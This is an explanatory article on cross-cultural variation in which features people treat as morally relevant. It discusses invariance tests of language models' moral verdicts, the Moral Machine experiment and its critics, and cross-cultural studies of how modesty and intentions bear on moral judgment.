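# Cross-cultural variation in which features people treat as morally relevant

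## What a paired moral test assumes about relevance

A morally relevant feature is a fact about a case that bears on what someone ought to do, or on how others should judge an act. On almost any view, the size of a theft is relevant and the colour of the thief's coat is not, but societies disagree about many other facts, such as a person's status, intention, or tie to the victim. Psychologists and anthropologists measure this disagreement by presenting the same short stories to people in different places. The disagreement now also matters to computer scientists who test the moral judgment of language models (the AI systems behind chatbots) by changing one supposedly irrelevant fact in a story and counting it as a fault if the model's answer changes.

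Paired cases are two versions of a moral case that differ in only one feature. For example, an employee pockets £50 from the till of a shop that belongs to a retired bus driver in one version and to a judge in the other. A verdict is the judgment that a person or a model gives on a case, such as "wrong", "permissible" or "the owner should dismiss her". If a model recommends a warning when the bus driver owns the shop and dismissal when the judge does, many readers will suspect it of deferring to rank.

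### How an invariance test works

An invariance test turns that suspicion into a score. The tester assumes that the varied feature is irrelevant and so expects the same verdict on both paired cases. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) adapted the method from software engineering in *Beyond Accuracy*, where they used it on programs that classify text as positive or negative. They swapped place names in tweets to airlines (a customer hoping for flights to Cuba became one hoping for flights to Canada) and checked whether the classification stayed the same. Google's commercial tool failed on 20.8% of these swaps. The test compares two outputs with each other, so nobody had to decide beforehand whether any tweet was positive. That makes it attractive in ethics, where correct answers are hard to establish.

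For the shop theft, the tester chooses the feature to vary, the owner's rank, and writes the two versions. Before the test is used, a validation panel has to confirm that rank makes no moral difference to the question. The panel might be ethicists, paid survey respondents or the researchers themselves. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues, 2026) used two experts for a related test, which compares the features that models list rather than their verdicts. The experts checked 30 altered cases and agreed almost completely. Once the panel approves the pair, the tester gives both versions to the model and compares the verdicts. A change of verdict between two paired cases is called a flip, and the model's score is the share of pairs that flip.

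A language model can answer the same text differently on different runs, so one changed verdict on one run is weak evidence of anything. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) runs each version of an insider-trading scenario 300 times, varying details such as the company's name and the formatting. Even then, if two versions have the same underlying rate of some verdict and that rate is near one half, their observed rates will often differ by several percentage points. Only a gap above about eight points would be surprising.

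A model can also get a low score by answering "wrong" to every story, since its answers never flip. Kilov and colleagues accept that invariance cannot establish correctness. In an article from the University of Alabama at Birmingham, the philosopher Joshua May distinguishes performance, which means giving acceptable answers, from competence, which means giving them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. Testers hope to find something closer to competence, and flips are supposed to expose answers that rest on other grounds.

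### The step that needs a moral judgment

A paired moral test depends on the assumption that the change between its two versions doesn't alter the right answer. Ribeiro and colleagues call such changes "label-preserving" and define an invariance test as one that uses them. Almost any English speaker can confirm that a change to a tweet about flights is label-preserving, but saying the same of the change to the shop theft already means taking a moral position on rank.

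Their paper also describes a related method, the directional expectation test, in which the tester expects the output to change in a certain direction. For example, adding "You are lame" to a tweet should not make the program rate it as more positive. A panel that thought it worse to steal from a judge could use the same pair of stories in a directional test and require a harsher verdict in the judge's version. A model that treated both owners alike would then fail.

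Paired moral tests sometimes rely on a single line in a prompt to ensure that the changed detail is morally irrelevant. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) includes a prompt to rewrite a dilemma with "exactly ONE morally irrelevant detail" changed, such as the weather or the time of day, without changing relationships, intentions or outcomes. These categories are sensible, but they reflect moral commitments. Even the time of day can matter morally, because it determines whether a meal breaks the fast for a Muslim observing Ramadan.

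*Discerning What Matters* (2025) points out that writers of moral vignettes usually leave out weather, décor and brand names, and that readers, following the ordinary conventions of conversation, assume that whatever remains is there for a reason. If a four-sentence story mentions that the shopkeeper is a judge, readers may look for some way to use that fact. So a flip may reflect a guess about why the writer mentioned rank, rather than a belief that rank matters. Adding other idle facts to both versions, such as the street or the opening hours, would probably weaken that cue, but wouldn't remove it.

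The choice of panel matters more when the feature is less trivial than the weather. Psychology has drawn most of its participants from WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) societies. *The weirdest people in the world?* (2010), a review by Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan, introduced the term, reported substantial variation in experimental results across populations, and objected to treating WEIRD samples as standard for the species. A panel recruited from the same societies could unanimously judge the owner's rank irrelevant, even if people elsewhere would disagree.

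A paired moral test that changes only who owns the stolen money assumes that the owner's standing is morally irrelevant. People in Kent around the year 600 might well have rejected that assumption. King Æthelberht's laws set the repayment for theft by the standing of the owner (Attenborough, 1922, *The Laws of the Earliest English Kings*). A freeman who stole from another freeman repaid three times the amount, but he repaid nine times if he stole from the king or a priest, eleven times if from a bishop, and twelve times if from the Church itself. At those rates, a freeman who took £50 from a shop's till would repay £150 if another freeman owned the shop and £550 if a bishop did.

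A legal tariff is imperfect evidence of what people thought was right. Kings and bishops had an interest in this one, and the only surviving manuscript dates from at least five centuries after Æthelberht. But the historian Bede does give a moral reason for the Church's share. In a passage that Attenborough reprints, he explains that it was meant to protect the clergy whose teaching the king had accepted.

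### Whether, which way and how much

Under the Kentish tariff, taking the money was an offence whoever owned it, and rank changed only the size of the penalty. A tester who asked "was it wrong?" would have got the same answer in every case. Saying that two cultures "disagree about status" can mean three different things: that they disagree about whether it counts, which way it counts or how much it counts.

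Suppose someone scores the seriousness of the first version as *b*, and changing the owner's rank adds an amount *w*, so the second version scores *b* + *w*. Rank matters to that person if *w* isn't zero. The sign of *w* shows the direction of the effect, and its size shows how strong the effect is. The verdict flips only if adding *w* moves the score across the line between, say, a warning and dismissal. If the line is at 5 and the first version scores 4.5, a person whose *w* is 0.8 ends at 5.3 and changes their verdict, while a person whose *w* is 0.3 ends at 4.8 and doesn't, even though both think rank matters in the same direction. If the first version had scored 3, neither verdict would have flipped. The number of flips therefore depends both on how much weight people give a feature and on how close the tester's cases happen to be to the line.

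A survey in the United States and China gives an example of a difference in how much a feature matters. Trautmann, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *High-status individuals are held to higher ethical standards*, described one of five misdeeds to each of 2,110 Americans and 923 residents of Shandong province. The misdeeds included keeping a mistaken bank transfer, tax or welfare fraud, and driving in an emergency lane. The wrongdoer had a high income in half the versions and a low income in the other half. On a scale from 0 to 10, Americans rated the acts as more harmful to society when the rich person committed them, 6.65 against 5.83. Respondents in Shandong leaned the same way, but the gap was smaller, 7.47 against 7.12.

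That difference in size is uncertain. The American gap exceeds the Chinese one by 0.47 points, and the published standard errors imply a margin of about 0.45 either way. The samples also differed, since the Americans came from an online marketplace for small paid tasks, whereas the Shandong survey aimed to represent the whole province. In the financial stories, the rich and poor offenders differed greatly in the sums at stake as well as in income. In the two non-financial stories, about the emergency lane and trafficking in endangered animals, Americans found the act almost equally acceptable whoever did it (2.69 against 2.73 for the lane). Some of the apparent response to rank may therefore be a response to the amount of money involved, which properly paired cases should hold constant.

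The same survey has a cleaner result on whether rank counts. Trautmann and colleagues asked how ethically the offender would behave in other situations, from 0 for very unethically to 10 for very ethically. Americans gave rich offenders 2.90 and poor ones 3.72, and the gap was just as wide for the emergency lane, where the sums of money in the financial stories cannot explain it. In Shandong the averages were 2.54 and 2.60. A sample of that size would very likely have picked up a gap as large as the American one, so the offender's income seems to have told Americans something about character that it did not tell respondents in Shandong. (This is an inference about the person and not, strictly, a verdict on the act.)

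The best-known case of a difference in direction concerns modesty. Lee, Xu and colleagues (2001), in *Taiwan and Mainland Chinese and Canadian children's categorization and evaluation*, read stories to children aged 7, 9 and 11 in which a child did something good or bad and then lied or told the truth about it. Most children in all three places agreed on which statements were lies. Canadian children of every age rated lying about one's own good deed as bad and admitting to it as good. In both Taiwan and mainland China, older children rated the lie more favourably and the truth less favourably than younger children did. Lee and colleagues attribute this to a growing awareness that people should be modest about their good deeds. Because the pattern appeared in both places despite large differences in politics, economy and schooling, they trace it to traditional values that children learn at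 home and at school.

More recent work makes the reversal look less complete. In *When Honesty Meets Modesty*, Ma, Chen and Yik (2026) told 97 children and 49 adult students in a Chinese city about two people who each answered two of four questions correctly on a test that their classmates had failed entirely. One reported the score truthfully, and the other claimed to have got nothing right. Participants still generally judged the truth-teller warmer and more competent, but this preference was much weaker among those who saw the liar as more modest. When asked whom to praise, 69% of the children and 51% of the adults chose the truth-teller. When the lie was a boast, 88% of the same adults had sided with the truth-teller.

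So for these adults, modesty roughly offset honesty but did not outweigh it. The two studies aren't strictly comparable, because one concerned good deeds and the other test scores, and Ma and colleagues had no Canadian group. The evidence supports only a narrow claim about how children rate lies about good deeds. That claim is still a problem for a panel, because two panels could agree that the modesty of a lie is relevant but require opposite verdicts from a model.

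### Treated as relevant, and relevant

All of this evidence concerns what people treat as relevant, and surveys are the right way to measure that. For example, *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* used seven simple stories of harm or injustice, including one about a man who steals a stranger's money, to test whether an act seems less wrong when it happened far away or long ago, or when an authority figure approves of it. The respondents lived in places as different as a Tsimane' community in South America, a village in western Ukraine and two cities in California. Their answers are facts about the respondents, and a larger sample would not settle whether distance really makes a theft less wrong, which is a matter for moral argument.

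Even if people everywhere treated a feature as morally relevant, it might not be. *Does it matter who harmed whom?* reports that in every country studied, participants generally judged the same violation to be worse when the victim was an insider rather than an outsider. Someone who believes that each person's suffering counts equally can accept this finding and consider the difference in judgment a bias that all these countries share. Disagreement also does not show that a feature is irrelevant, or that there is no correct answer.

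The shop example shows what moral argument looks like. The case against considering rank is that the employee took the same sum and broke the same trust whoever owned the till. One reply is that the bus driver will probably miss £50 more than the judge will. But then the size of the loss is what matters morally and rank is only a rough sign of it, so a careful tester would give both owners the same income and run the test again. Another reply, closer to the Kentish one, is that an offence against someone who holds an office is also an offence against the institution. That has some force for a bishop's church plate, but most people today would give it very little weight for a judge's corner shop. Still, someone who accepted this reply and applied it consistently would hold a position others could argue with, and it would be odd to call their two verdicts a slip.

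A validation panel's vote is a small survey of what its members treat as relevant, but the invariance test uses it as if it had established what is relevant. Marking a model's verdicts against an answer key invites the objection that reasonable people would write different keys. An invariance test only partly avoids this objection. Nobody has to say what the right verdict on the theft is, but the panel has still ruled that it is the same for both owners. If a panel in another country would rule differently, a model's change from a warning to dismissal is an error by the first panel's judgment and the expected answer by the second's, and the tester cannot determine from the change alone which judgment to use.

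## What the Moral Machine found across countries

Panels in two countries could rule differently on the same feature. One way to find out whether they would is to put the same kind of case to people in many countries and measure how much each feature affects their choices. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) did this with a website about unavoidable car crashes, which gathered 39.61 million decisions from visitors in 233 countries and territories between June 2016 and December 2017.

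### How the website worked

Every dilemma on the site shows a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. If the car stays on course it kills one group, and if it swerves it kills another. The visitor sees a simple picture of each outcome and must click on one to answer the question "What should the self-driving car do?" Each group has one to five members, drawn from 20 characters that include a baby in a stroller, a pregnant woman, a homeless person, a criminal and a dog.

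The design varies nine factors. Six concern the potential victims: species (humans or pets), number, age, sex, physical fitness and social status. Visitors complete sessions of 13 dilemmas, two on each of these six factors and one with entirely random characters. The other three factors vary at random: which group dies if the car does nothing, whether one group is inside the car, and whether pedestrians are crossing with or against the light. There are about 26 million possible combinations, so a visitor would almost never see the same dilemma twice.

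The age dilemmas closely resemble the paired cases of an invariance test. The program that generates them chooses up to five pairs of characters who differ only in age, such as a girl and a woman or a man and an elderly man, and puts the younger member of each pair on one side and the older on the other. The two groups therefore match in number and sex. An invariance test presents each version to a model separately, but a visitor to the Moral Machine sees both groups in one picture and has to choose between them, which makes the age difference hard to miss.

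The status dilemmas are cruder because the published effect compares homeless people with business executives, who differ in income, housing and, in many people's minds, much else. It would be risky to infer from this comparison how the same visitors would choose between a judge and a bus driver.

(The site also offered three classic trolley dilemmas, the subject of *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries by 70,000 participants*, and researchers have since put the car dilemmas to language models.)

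### What an AMCE measures

Awad and colleagues report each factor's influence as an average marginal component effect (AMCE), the average change in the chance of being spared when one attribute changes and the others vary at random. The AMCE for age is the share of dilemmas in which the younger group survives minus the share in which the older group does, calculated separately for each set of background circumstances and then averaged. Because the program assigns the attributes at random, the difference reflects the effect of age itself rather than of something associated with it.

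Suppose visitors judge 200 dilemmas between a group of children and a group of elderly people, where only one group is crossing legally.

| Who is crossing legally | Dilemmas | Children survive | Elderly survive | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The children | 100 | 90% | 10% | 0.80 |
| The elderly people | 100 | 60% | 40% | 0.20 |

The AMCE of being young is the average of the two differences, (0.80 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.50. The same answers also give the AMCE of crossing legally. The law-abiding group survives in 90 dilemmas of the first kind and 40 of the second, or 65% of the total, and the law-breaking group survives in the other 35%, so the AMCE is 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30.

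An AMCE of 0.50 for sparing the young means that the young were spared 75% of the time and the old 25%, because one group always survives and the two shares must add up to 100% with a gap of 50 points. It does not mean that half of the visitors favoured the young.

The size of an AMCE also depends on which dilemmas researchers show. If the site had shown the first kind of dilemma 300 times and the second kind 100 times, pooling the answers without weighting them would have given 0.65, even though nobody's view of age or jaywalking had changed. Awad and colleagues showed dilemmas without traffic signals more often than dilemmas with them, so they weighted the answers to correct for this.

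The main results leave out a small number of later dilemmas that set like against like, such as women against women. According to the supplement to their paper, including these dilemmas and giving them equal weight would have cut five of the nine effects in half. In a dilemma between two groups of children, one group always dies, so children survive 50% of the time. If half of the dilemmas in the invented example were of this kind, or set elderly people against elderly people, the children's survival rate would fall from 75% to 62.5% and the rate for elderly people would rise from 25% to 37.5%, reducing the effect from 0.5 to 0.25. An AMCE therefore doesn't measure how much weight people give to age in general, though it does allow comparisons between groups of people who faced the same mix of dilemmas.

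An average can also hide disagreement. The AMCE would be 0.50 whether every visitor spared the children three times in four, or three quarters of visitors always spared them and the rest never did. An AMCE of zero might mean that everyone ignored age, or that everyone treated it as relevant but half consistently favoured the young and half consistently favoured the old.

### The worldwide pattern

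Across all countries, the AMCE for sparing the young was 0.49, meaning the younger group survived in roughly three quarters of the age dilemmas. Only the preferences for sparing humans over pets and more lives over fewer were stronger. The next strongest preference was for sparing people who crossed legally, followed by people of higher status, the physically fit, and women. Preferences for sparing pedestrians over passengers and for letting the car stay on course (an effect of just 0.06) were weak.

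Awad and colleagues also ranked the individual characters, and criminals ranked below dogs. The ranking used the random dilemmas in which a character stood alone on one side. Visitors were 15 percentage points more likely to spare a girl than an adult man or woman, and 16 points less likely to spare a cat.

Nearly half a million visitors filled in a survey about their age, sex, income, education, politics and religion. None of these characteristics divided visitors into groups with opposite preferences. Men, for example, also preferred to spare women, though less strongly than women did.

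Awad and colleagues point out that the public preference on age conflicts with an official rule. In 2017 the German Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving issued rules for crashes of this kind, one of which prohibits any distinction based on personal features such as age. Much like a validation panel, the commission excluded a feature that most visitors to the site had used.

### Sorting countries into three clusters

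Awad and colleagues compared the 130 countries that had at least 100 respondents, calculating nine AMCEs for each. Countries differ a lot in how strongly they favour humans over pets, for example, but very little in how strongly they favour letting the car stay on course. To put the nine factors on a common scale, the researchers converted each effect into a standardised score, or z-score, which is the country's effect minus the average across countries, divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how spread out the countries are). A score of 0 is average, and a score of −2 is two standard deviations below average.

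Each country then has nine scores, which work like coordinates, and the Euclidean distance between two countries is the straight-line distance between their positions. It equals the square root of the sum of the squared differences on the nine scores. Two countries that differ by one standard deviation on age, two on status and none on the other scores are √(1 + 4), or about 2.24, apart.

The clustering uses Ward's method, which starts with each country as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose merger adds least to the spread within clusters. Merging clusters of *m* and *n* countries whose average positions are a distance *d* apart adds *mn*/(*m* + *n*) × *d*² to that spread. Merging the two countries in the example would add ½ × 5 = 2.5. The process continues until all the countries belong to one cluster, and the record of the mergers forms a tree. The three clusters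 that Awad and colleagues describe are its three main branches.

The first branch, called Western, contains North America and many European countries with Protestant, Catholic and Orthodox traditions. Respondents there lean more towards letting the car stay on course than respondents in the other branches.

The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. Respondents there show a much weaker preference than those elsewhere for sparing the young and for sparing people of higher status.

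Both of those preferences are strongest in the Southern cluster, which combines Latin America with France and some territories of French influence. Visitors from these countries also have a particularly strong preference for sparing women and the physically fit, and a much weaker one for sparing humans over pets. Visitors from all three clusters favour pedestrians over passengers, and people who cross legally over people who don't, to about the same degree.

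The labels are only loosely geographical. When the researchers cut the tree into nine clusters instead of three, the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom were in the same cluster as Vietnam, Tunisia and Qatar. The researchers compared these nine clusters with the nine cultural groups on the Inglehart–Welzel map, a well-known classification of countries. When each cluster was matched to one cultural group, about 54% of countries fell where the map would put them. That is a far higher share than in 1,000 random groupings, so the clusters partly reflect culture.

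### Relative differences and shared directions

Standardised scores show only where a country stands relative to the others. Suppose the average effect for age were 0.50 and the standard deviation 0.05. A country with an effect of 0.40 would then score −2, and one with an effect of 0.60 would score +2. The younger group would survive in 70% of dilemmas in the first country and in 80% in the second, but a reader who saw only a chart of z-scores might conclude that the first country prefers to save the old.

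In the supplement's plots, the countries' effects range from roughly 0.4 to 0.6 for age, about 0.2 to 0.5 for status, and about 0.3 to 0.7 for humans over pets. The preference for sparing the young is therefore fairly large even in the Eastern cluster, where it is weaker than elsewhere. The effect for sparing women falls to about zero in some places, but visitors in nearly all countries preferred to spare them.

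The Moral Machine therefore found that countries differ almost entirely in how much features count, whereas the research on modesty pointed to a difference in the direction in which a feature counts. If a dilemma varied only the victims' age, most people in each of the 130 countries would probably make the same choice. Differences in weight could still change the majority's choice when two features conflict, as when the car must hit either one child or two elderly people. The site rarely tested conflicts between age and number, because its age dilemmas kept the groups equal in size. Such conflicts could arise only in the one random dilemma of each session.

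Standardising also gives every factor the same spread, so small absolute differences can count for as much as large ones. The effects for staying on course run only from about 0 to 0.09, yet a country's position in that range influences its cluster as much as its position on humans and pets.

Sampling error also affects the results for countries with few respondents. The number of respondents per country ranges from 101 to 448,125. If 101 people each complete one session, they make about 200 decisions about age, and sampling error alone could move the country's effect by about 0.12 in either direction. That uncertainty is about as wide as the whole range of effects across countries. With 10,000 respondents, the margin shrinks to about 0.01. There is enough data to make the broad pattern convincing, but the position in the tree of any one country with few respondents is unreliable.

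### What goes with the differences

Awad and colleagues tested whether countries' preferences were correlated with other facts about those countries. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings of the countries are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

| Characteristic of the country | Moral Machine result | Countries | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism | Sparing more lives | 87 | 0.50 |
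| Cultural distance from the US | Distance from the US across the nine preferences | 72 | 0.49 |
| Individualism | Sparing the young | 87 | 0.43 |
| Income inequality | Sparing people of higher status | 98 | 0.41 |
| GDP per person | Sparing people who cross legally | 110 | 0.34 |
| Rule of law | Sparing people who cross legally | 122 | 0.30 |
| Women's health and survival relative to men's | Sparing women | 104 | 0.29 |

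The individualism scores come from surveys, largely of IBM employees, that measure how far people see themselves as independent of a larger group. Awad and colleagues suggest that the preference for the young is weaker in less individualistic countries because those cultures expect people to respect their elders. If so, countries really differ in how they weigh age, although the less individualistic ones still favor the young.

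The rule-of-law result may have a different kind of explanation. Visitors from countries with weaker institutions were more forgiving of people who crossed against the light, and Awad and colleagues think this is because they are used to seeing people break rules and seldom get punished. If so, people in two countries might agree that recklessness counts against a pedestrian but disagree about whether jaywalking is reckless. A paired test that varied the traffic signal would show a difference between the countries whether they disagreed about what is reckless or about whether recklessness matters.

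The correlation of 0.41 between a country's inequality and its visitors' preference for sparing people of higher status has at least three possible explanations. Daily experience of inequality might shape people's moral preferences, or a society's attitude to equality might influence both its income distribution and its visitors' choices. The third is that, according to the supplement, people of higher status are probably overrepresented among the site's visitors, especially in unequal countries, so the correlation might partly reflect who had the time and the internet connection to play, not just what people in those countries think about status.

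The most general result is that countries culturally more distant from the United States also tend to differ more from it on the Moral Machine. The measure of cultural distance uses a wide range of answers to the World Values Survey, most of which have nothing to do with cars. The relationship remains after accounting for geographical distance, but in a regression on 65 countries, the two distances together account for only about 18% of the variation. This suggests that a panel of Americans would be a somewhat worse guide to preferences in culturally distant countries, but that cultural distance alone would not predict very well where the panel would be a poor guide.

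### Who the visitors were

The respondents heard about the website and chose to visit it, rather than being sampled. Among those who gave demographic details, only 27% were women, and most were in their twenties or thirties and had been to college.

To test how much the makeup of the sample mattered, Awad and colleagues reweighted (post-stratified) their American data to match the population. If men make up 70% of a sample but half of the population, each man's answers are multiplied by 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71, and each woman's by 0.5/0.3, or about 1.67. The researchers weighted 300 combinations of age, sex, income and education this way, using census data on 15 million people. Twenty combinations had no Moral Machine respondents, but they covered less than 4% of the population. After reweighting, every effect kept its direction and rank except the small preference for sparing pedestrians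 over passengers.

This is somewhat reassuring about the United States, but reweighting assumes that a retired woman who plays an online game about car crashes resembles retired women who don't, which may be false. Awad and colleagues acknowledge this, and that they would have to repeat the reweighting for the other 129 countries. The gap between the site's visitors and the general population matters most when comparing countries. Young, educated internet users in different countries may be more alike than their compatriots are, in which case the site's data would understate the differences between countries. But visitors from poorer countries may be a more select group than visitors from rich ones, which could create differences that don't exist between the general populations.

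Awad and colleagues reply that their results correlate with established measures of culture and economics, which random noise would not. This is a good argument against noise but a weaker one against bias in who takes part, because internet access also varies with a country's wealth.

Awad and colleagues warn policymakers not to treat the data as "the final word on societal preferences". Dewitt, Fischhoff and Sahlin (2019) went further in a one-page contribution to *Nature* titled *'Moral machine' experiment is no basis for policymaking*. *The Immoral Machine* (2019) attacks the idea of finding out what the public prefers and programming vehicles to match, and accuses Awad and colleagues of reckless assumptions about the nature of morality and law. Members of the Moral Machine team have since described the role of such surveys as "modest yet valuable". In *Why We Should Crowdsource AI Ethics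 (and How to Do So Responsibly)*, published in Behavioral Scientist, they compare crowdsourcing to opinion polls and public comment periods, which inform a decision without settling it.

The objection in *The Immoral Machine* is about what follows from public opinion, so it does little to weaken the Moral Machine's description of what its visitors chose.

### What a forced choice shows about relevance

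Visitors had to choose, which is a more serious problem for the description itself. Someone who thinks sex should make no difference still has to pick between a group of men and a group of women. They might choose at random, or by whether the car would have to swerve. But they might also use sex as a tiebreaker, and the AMCE would then record a preference they would never have volunteered.

Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested this by asking 1,174 Americans and 1,178 Britons, in samples designed to resemble the two populations, how self-driving cars should be programmed. A randomly chosen half had to choose which group to save, for instance whether to kill men to save women or kill women to save men. The other half had the added option of treating the lives of both groups equally.

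When people had to pick a side, their answers closely matched the worldwide results of the Moral Machine. This supports Awad and colleagues on one point, since it suggests that self-selection didn't produce the main pattern, at least in these two countries. When people could also choose equal treatment, the pattern changed almost completely. Among those who had to pick a side, 87.7% chose to save women over men, but 97.9% of those with the extra option chose to treat the sexes equally. About 80% chose equal treatment for children and elderly people. Equal treatment was the most common answer on every factor except the number of lives.

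Because participants were assigned at random, about 98% of those who had to pick a side would presumably have chosen to treat the sexes equally if they could. Even if the remaining 2% all chose to save women, nearly 86 of the 87.7 percentage points must have come from people who would have preferred the car to ignore sex. A feature can therefore have a large effect in a forced choice even when almost everyone thinks it should not count.

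In their reply, Awad and colleagues object that the wording of both original options mentions killing, while the option of treating lives equally doesn't. One could just as accurately describe that option as letting the car "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people", which sounds much less attractive. Bigman and Gray had anticipated part of this objection in a second study of 843 Americans, where the third option was to decide who to save and who to kill without considering personal features. Awad and colleagues note that with that wording, support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions.

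The wording matters, but it doesn't explain most of the result. In the second study, 92.6% of participants still wanted cars to ignore sex, 88.8% wanted them to ignore fitness and 84.7% wanted them to ignore status. The exception was obedience to the law, where 53.1% preferred to spare people who crossed legally. In a third study, Bigman and Gray asked 993 Americans which of two cars should be allowed on the road. One car's decisions depended only on facts about the situation, such as the number of lives, while the other's also depended on the victims' personal features. Of the participants, 89.9% chose the first car.

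Awad and colleagues also had previously unpublished evidence. After a session, visitors to the Moral Machine could use sliders to say how much each of the nine factors should matter. The slider for age ran from a baby to an elderly person, and the midpoint meant treating them equally. The final positions for 585,531 users confirm most of the original results. Users favoured humans, larger numbers, the young and people who crossed legally, and the midpoint was not the most common choice for any of these. The midpoint was the most common choice for sex, fitness, pedestrians against passengers, and staying on course, where the original effects had been weaker.

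The two methods gave different results for age. The slider results suggest that many people stand by their preference for the young even when they can easily drop it, while most of Bigman and Gray's participants rejected that preference. But both methods may have affected the answers. Each slider started at an estimate of the user's own preference, based on the choices they had just made, which may have discouraged them from moving it to the middle. The pattern was the same among users who did move a given slider, but they may not have moved it far. Bigman and Gray asked about a general policy without showing anyone a particular crash, and people may endorse equality as a rule but abandon it when they see a child in the road.

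Neither side's evidence shows whether support for equal treatment varies between countries. Bigman and Gray studied only Americans and Britons, and the reply pools slider responses from users in all countries. Visitors from the Southern cluster, who were particularly inclined to spare women, might keep that preference even if they could choose to treat the sexes alike. Or they might choose equal treatment, as nearly everyone in the British and American samples did, in which case the clusters would differ mainly in how people choose when they have to favor one sex. Anyone designing an invariance test needs to know which is true, because sex would be a contested feature only in the first case.

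The gap between what visitors chose and what they endorsed is clearest for social status. In the dilemmas, visitors tended to spare executives over homeless people, but when they set the slider for status, the most common position was equality. Awad and colleagues interpret this as an implicit bias that users would probably be unhappy to see a car act on. If so, a validation panel of the site's visitors would probably have certified social status as irrelevant, and many of its members would then have failed an invariance test based on that judgment.

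## Whether intentions and accidents count in every society

The Moral Machine's dilemmas leave out intention, which many people would rank among the most important moral features, because the car's brakes have failed and nobody means to hit anyone. Psychologists had plenty of evidence that people consider whether harm was done on purpose, but almost all of it came from large industrialised societies. Anthropologists had described places where an accidental killing called for the same revenge or payment as a murder.

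### Ten societies and four misdeeds

Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016), in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, presented 322 people in ten societies with short stories about wrongdoing. Eight were small-scale societies of hunter-gatherers, herders or small farmers, including the Hadza of Tanzania, the Himba of Namibia and villagers on Yasawa Island in Fiji. The other two were Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, in rural Ukraine.

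The stories covered four misdeeds: a man takes someone else's bag from a marketplace, hits another man, puts insecticide in the village's water, or eats a food the community disapproves of. Each story had four versions. In one the man simply did it, and in another he did it by accident (he mistook the bag for his own, for example). The other two didn't mention his intention, but gave him either a motive, such as having seen expensive things in the bag, or a reason not to bother, such as having seen nothing of value.

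Each participant heard every misdeed once, each in a different kind of version. The effect of intention is therefore a difference between people who heard different versions of the same misdeed. Participants rated on five-point scales how bad the act was, whether the man deserved punishment or reward, and what others would think of him. Answers to the three questions were closely correlated.

Barrett and colleagues grouped the intentional and motivated versions as "high intent" and the other two as "low intent", because the two contrasts had similar effects. They then fitted an ordered logit model, which suits ranked answers whose steps may differ in size. The model estimates the odds that an answer falls on the harsher side of a given point on the scale, such as the line between "neutral" and "bad". The logarithm of those odds is a sum of contributions from the man's intent, the society,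 the misdeed, the participant and other factors. High intent adds 1.62 to this sum, which multiplies the odds of a harsher answer by about five (*e* to the power of 1.62).

Multiplying the odds of a harsher answer by five doesn't make that answer five times as likely. If half of the listeners call an accident bad (odds of 1 to 1), the model predicts that 83% will call the deliberate act bad (odds of 5 to 1). If only 10% call the accident bad, the model predicts that 36% will call the deliberate act bad.

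The effect varied widely across societies, with a standard deviation of 0.51 on the logarithmic scale. High intent would multiply the odds by about 3 in a society one standard deviation below average, and by about 8 in a society one standard deviation above. The effect was largest in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa. The overall effect was not significant among the Himba or on Yasawa.

The effect of intent also depended on the misdeed. High intent multiplied the odds of a harsher judgment by 20 for theft and by 7 for poisoning, but only by 1.5 for the food case. The effect varied most between societies for theft. For both theft and poisoning, intent mattered a great deal in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa but little or not at all among the Hadza, the Himba and the Yasawans, even though participants overall rated these two misdeeds as the worst for the victims.

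Two societies could show no effect of intention for different reasons, and someone who looked only for a change in judgment would miss the difference. In Los Angeles, the food meant to draw disapproval was dog meat, but people rated eating it as roughly neutral whether or not the man knew what it was, so his ignorance had nothing to excuse. The Hadza version used snake meat, and the Hadza rated eating it as bad in both cases.

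The samples averaged only 32 people per society, so the result for one misdeed in one society typically compares about 16 people with another 16. A large effect would show up, but a moderate one could easily go unnoticed.

### Which excuses people accept

In a second set of stories, one man always hit another, but the reason varied. In some versions he was defending himself, or trying to reach a bucket to put out a fire. In others he had a history of mental illness, or wrongly believed that he was stopping a real fight. In the last version, he believed that hitting a weak person to toughen him up was praiseworthy, but the rest of his community did not.

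Self-defence and the fire were strong excuses almost everywhere, often bringing the judgment close to neutral. People in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa even rated self-defence as good. Mental illness and the mistake about the fight were strong excuses in those two places, but not on Yasawa. No society was more lenient towards the man with unusual moral beliefs than towards one who hit someone for no stated reason.

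Barrett and colleagues conclude that the evidence contradicts a strong hypothesis, that people everywhere consider the reasons for an act in most moral judgments, particularly about harm. They find support for a weak hypothesis, that reasons play some part in every society. The Yasawan evidence for the weak hypothesis comes entirely from the second set of stories. But bystanders can see an attacker with a knife or a burning building, so a person could excuse the blow without considering what the man was thinking. The mistake about the fight is a better test, because only the man's belief distinguishes that blow from an ordinary assault. On Yasawa, that belief did not excuse the blow at all.

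### What the Yasawan answers mean

In *How not to combine ethnography and experiments* (2016), the anthropologist and cognitive scientist Dan Sperber criticizes the Yasawan results. He doubts that notions such as "bad action", "on purpose" and "punishment" are similar enough across cultures for researchers to compare the answers numerically. He points out that the Yasawans judged all four misdeeds about equally mildly, and suggests they may have thought the proper way to answer was to point to the middle of the scale each time. The theft story also involved strangers, whereas nearly all Yasawans know each other and, according to earlier fieldwork, they are more tolerant of theft from outsiders such as tourist resorts.

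H. Clark Barrett, the lead author, conceded in his reply to Sperber that "some, much, or all" of the variation might come from how people interpreted the stories. He described the study as a first measurement of the variation, which later work would explain. He also argued that the answers were at least moral judgments, since people who called an act very bad also wanted the man punished and expected others to think badly of him. Experienced ethnographers had helped design and translate the stories at each site.

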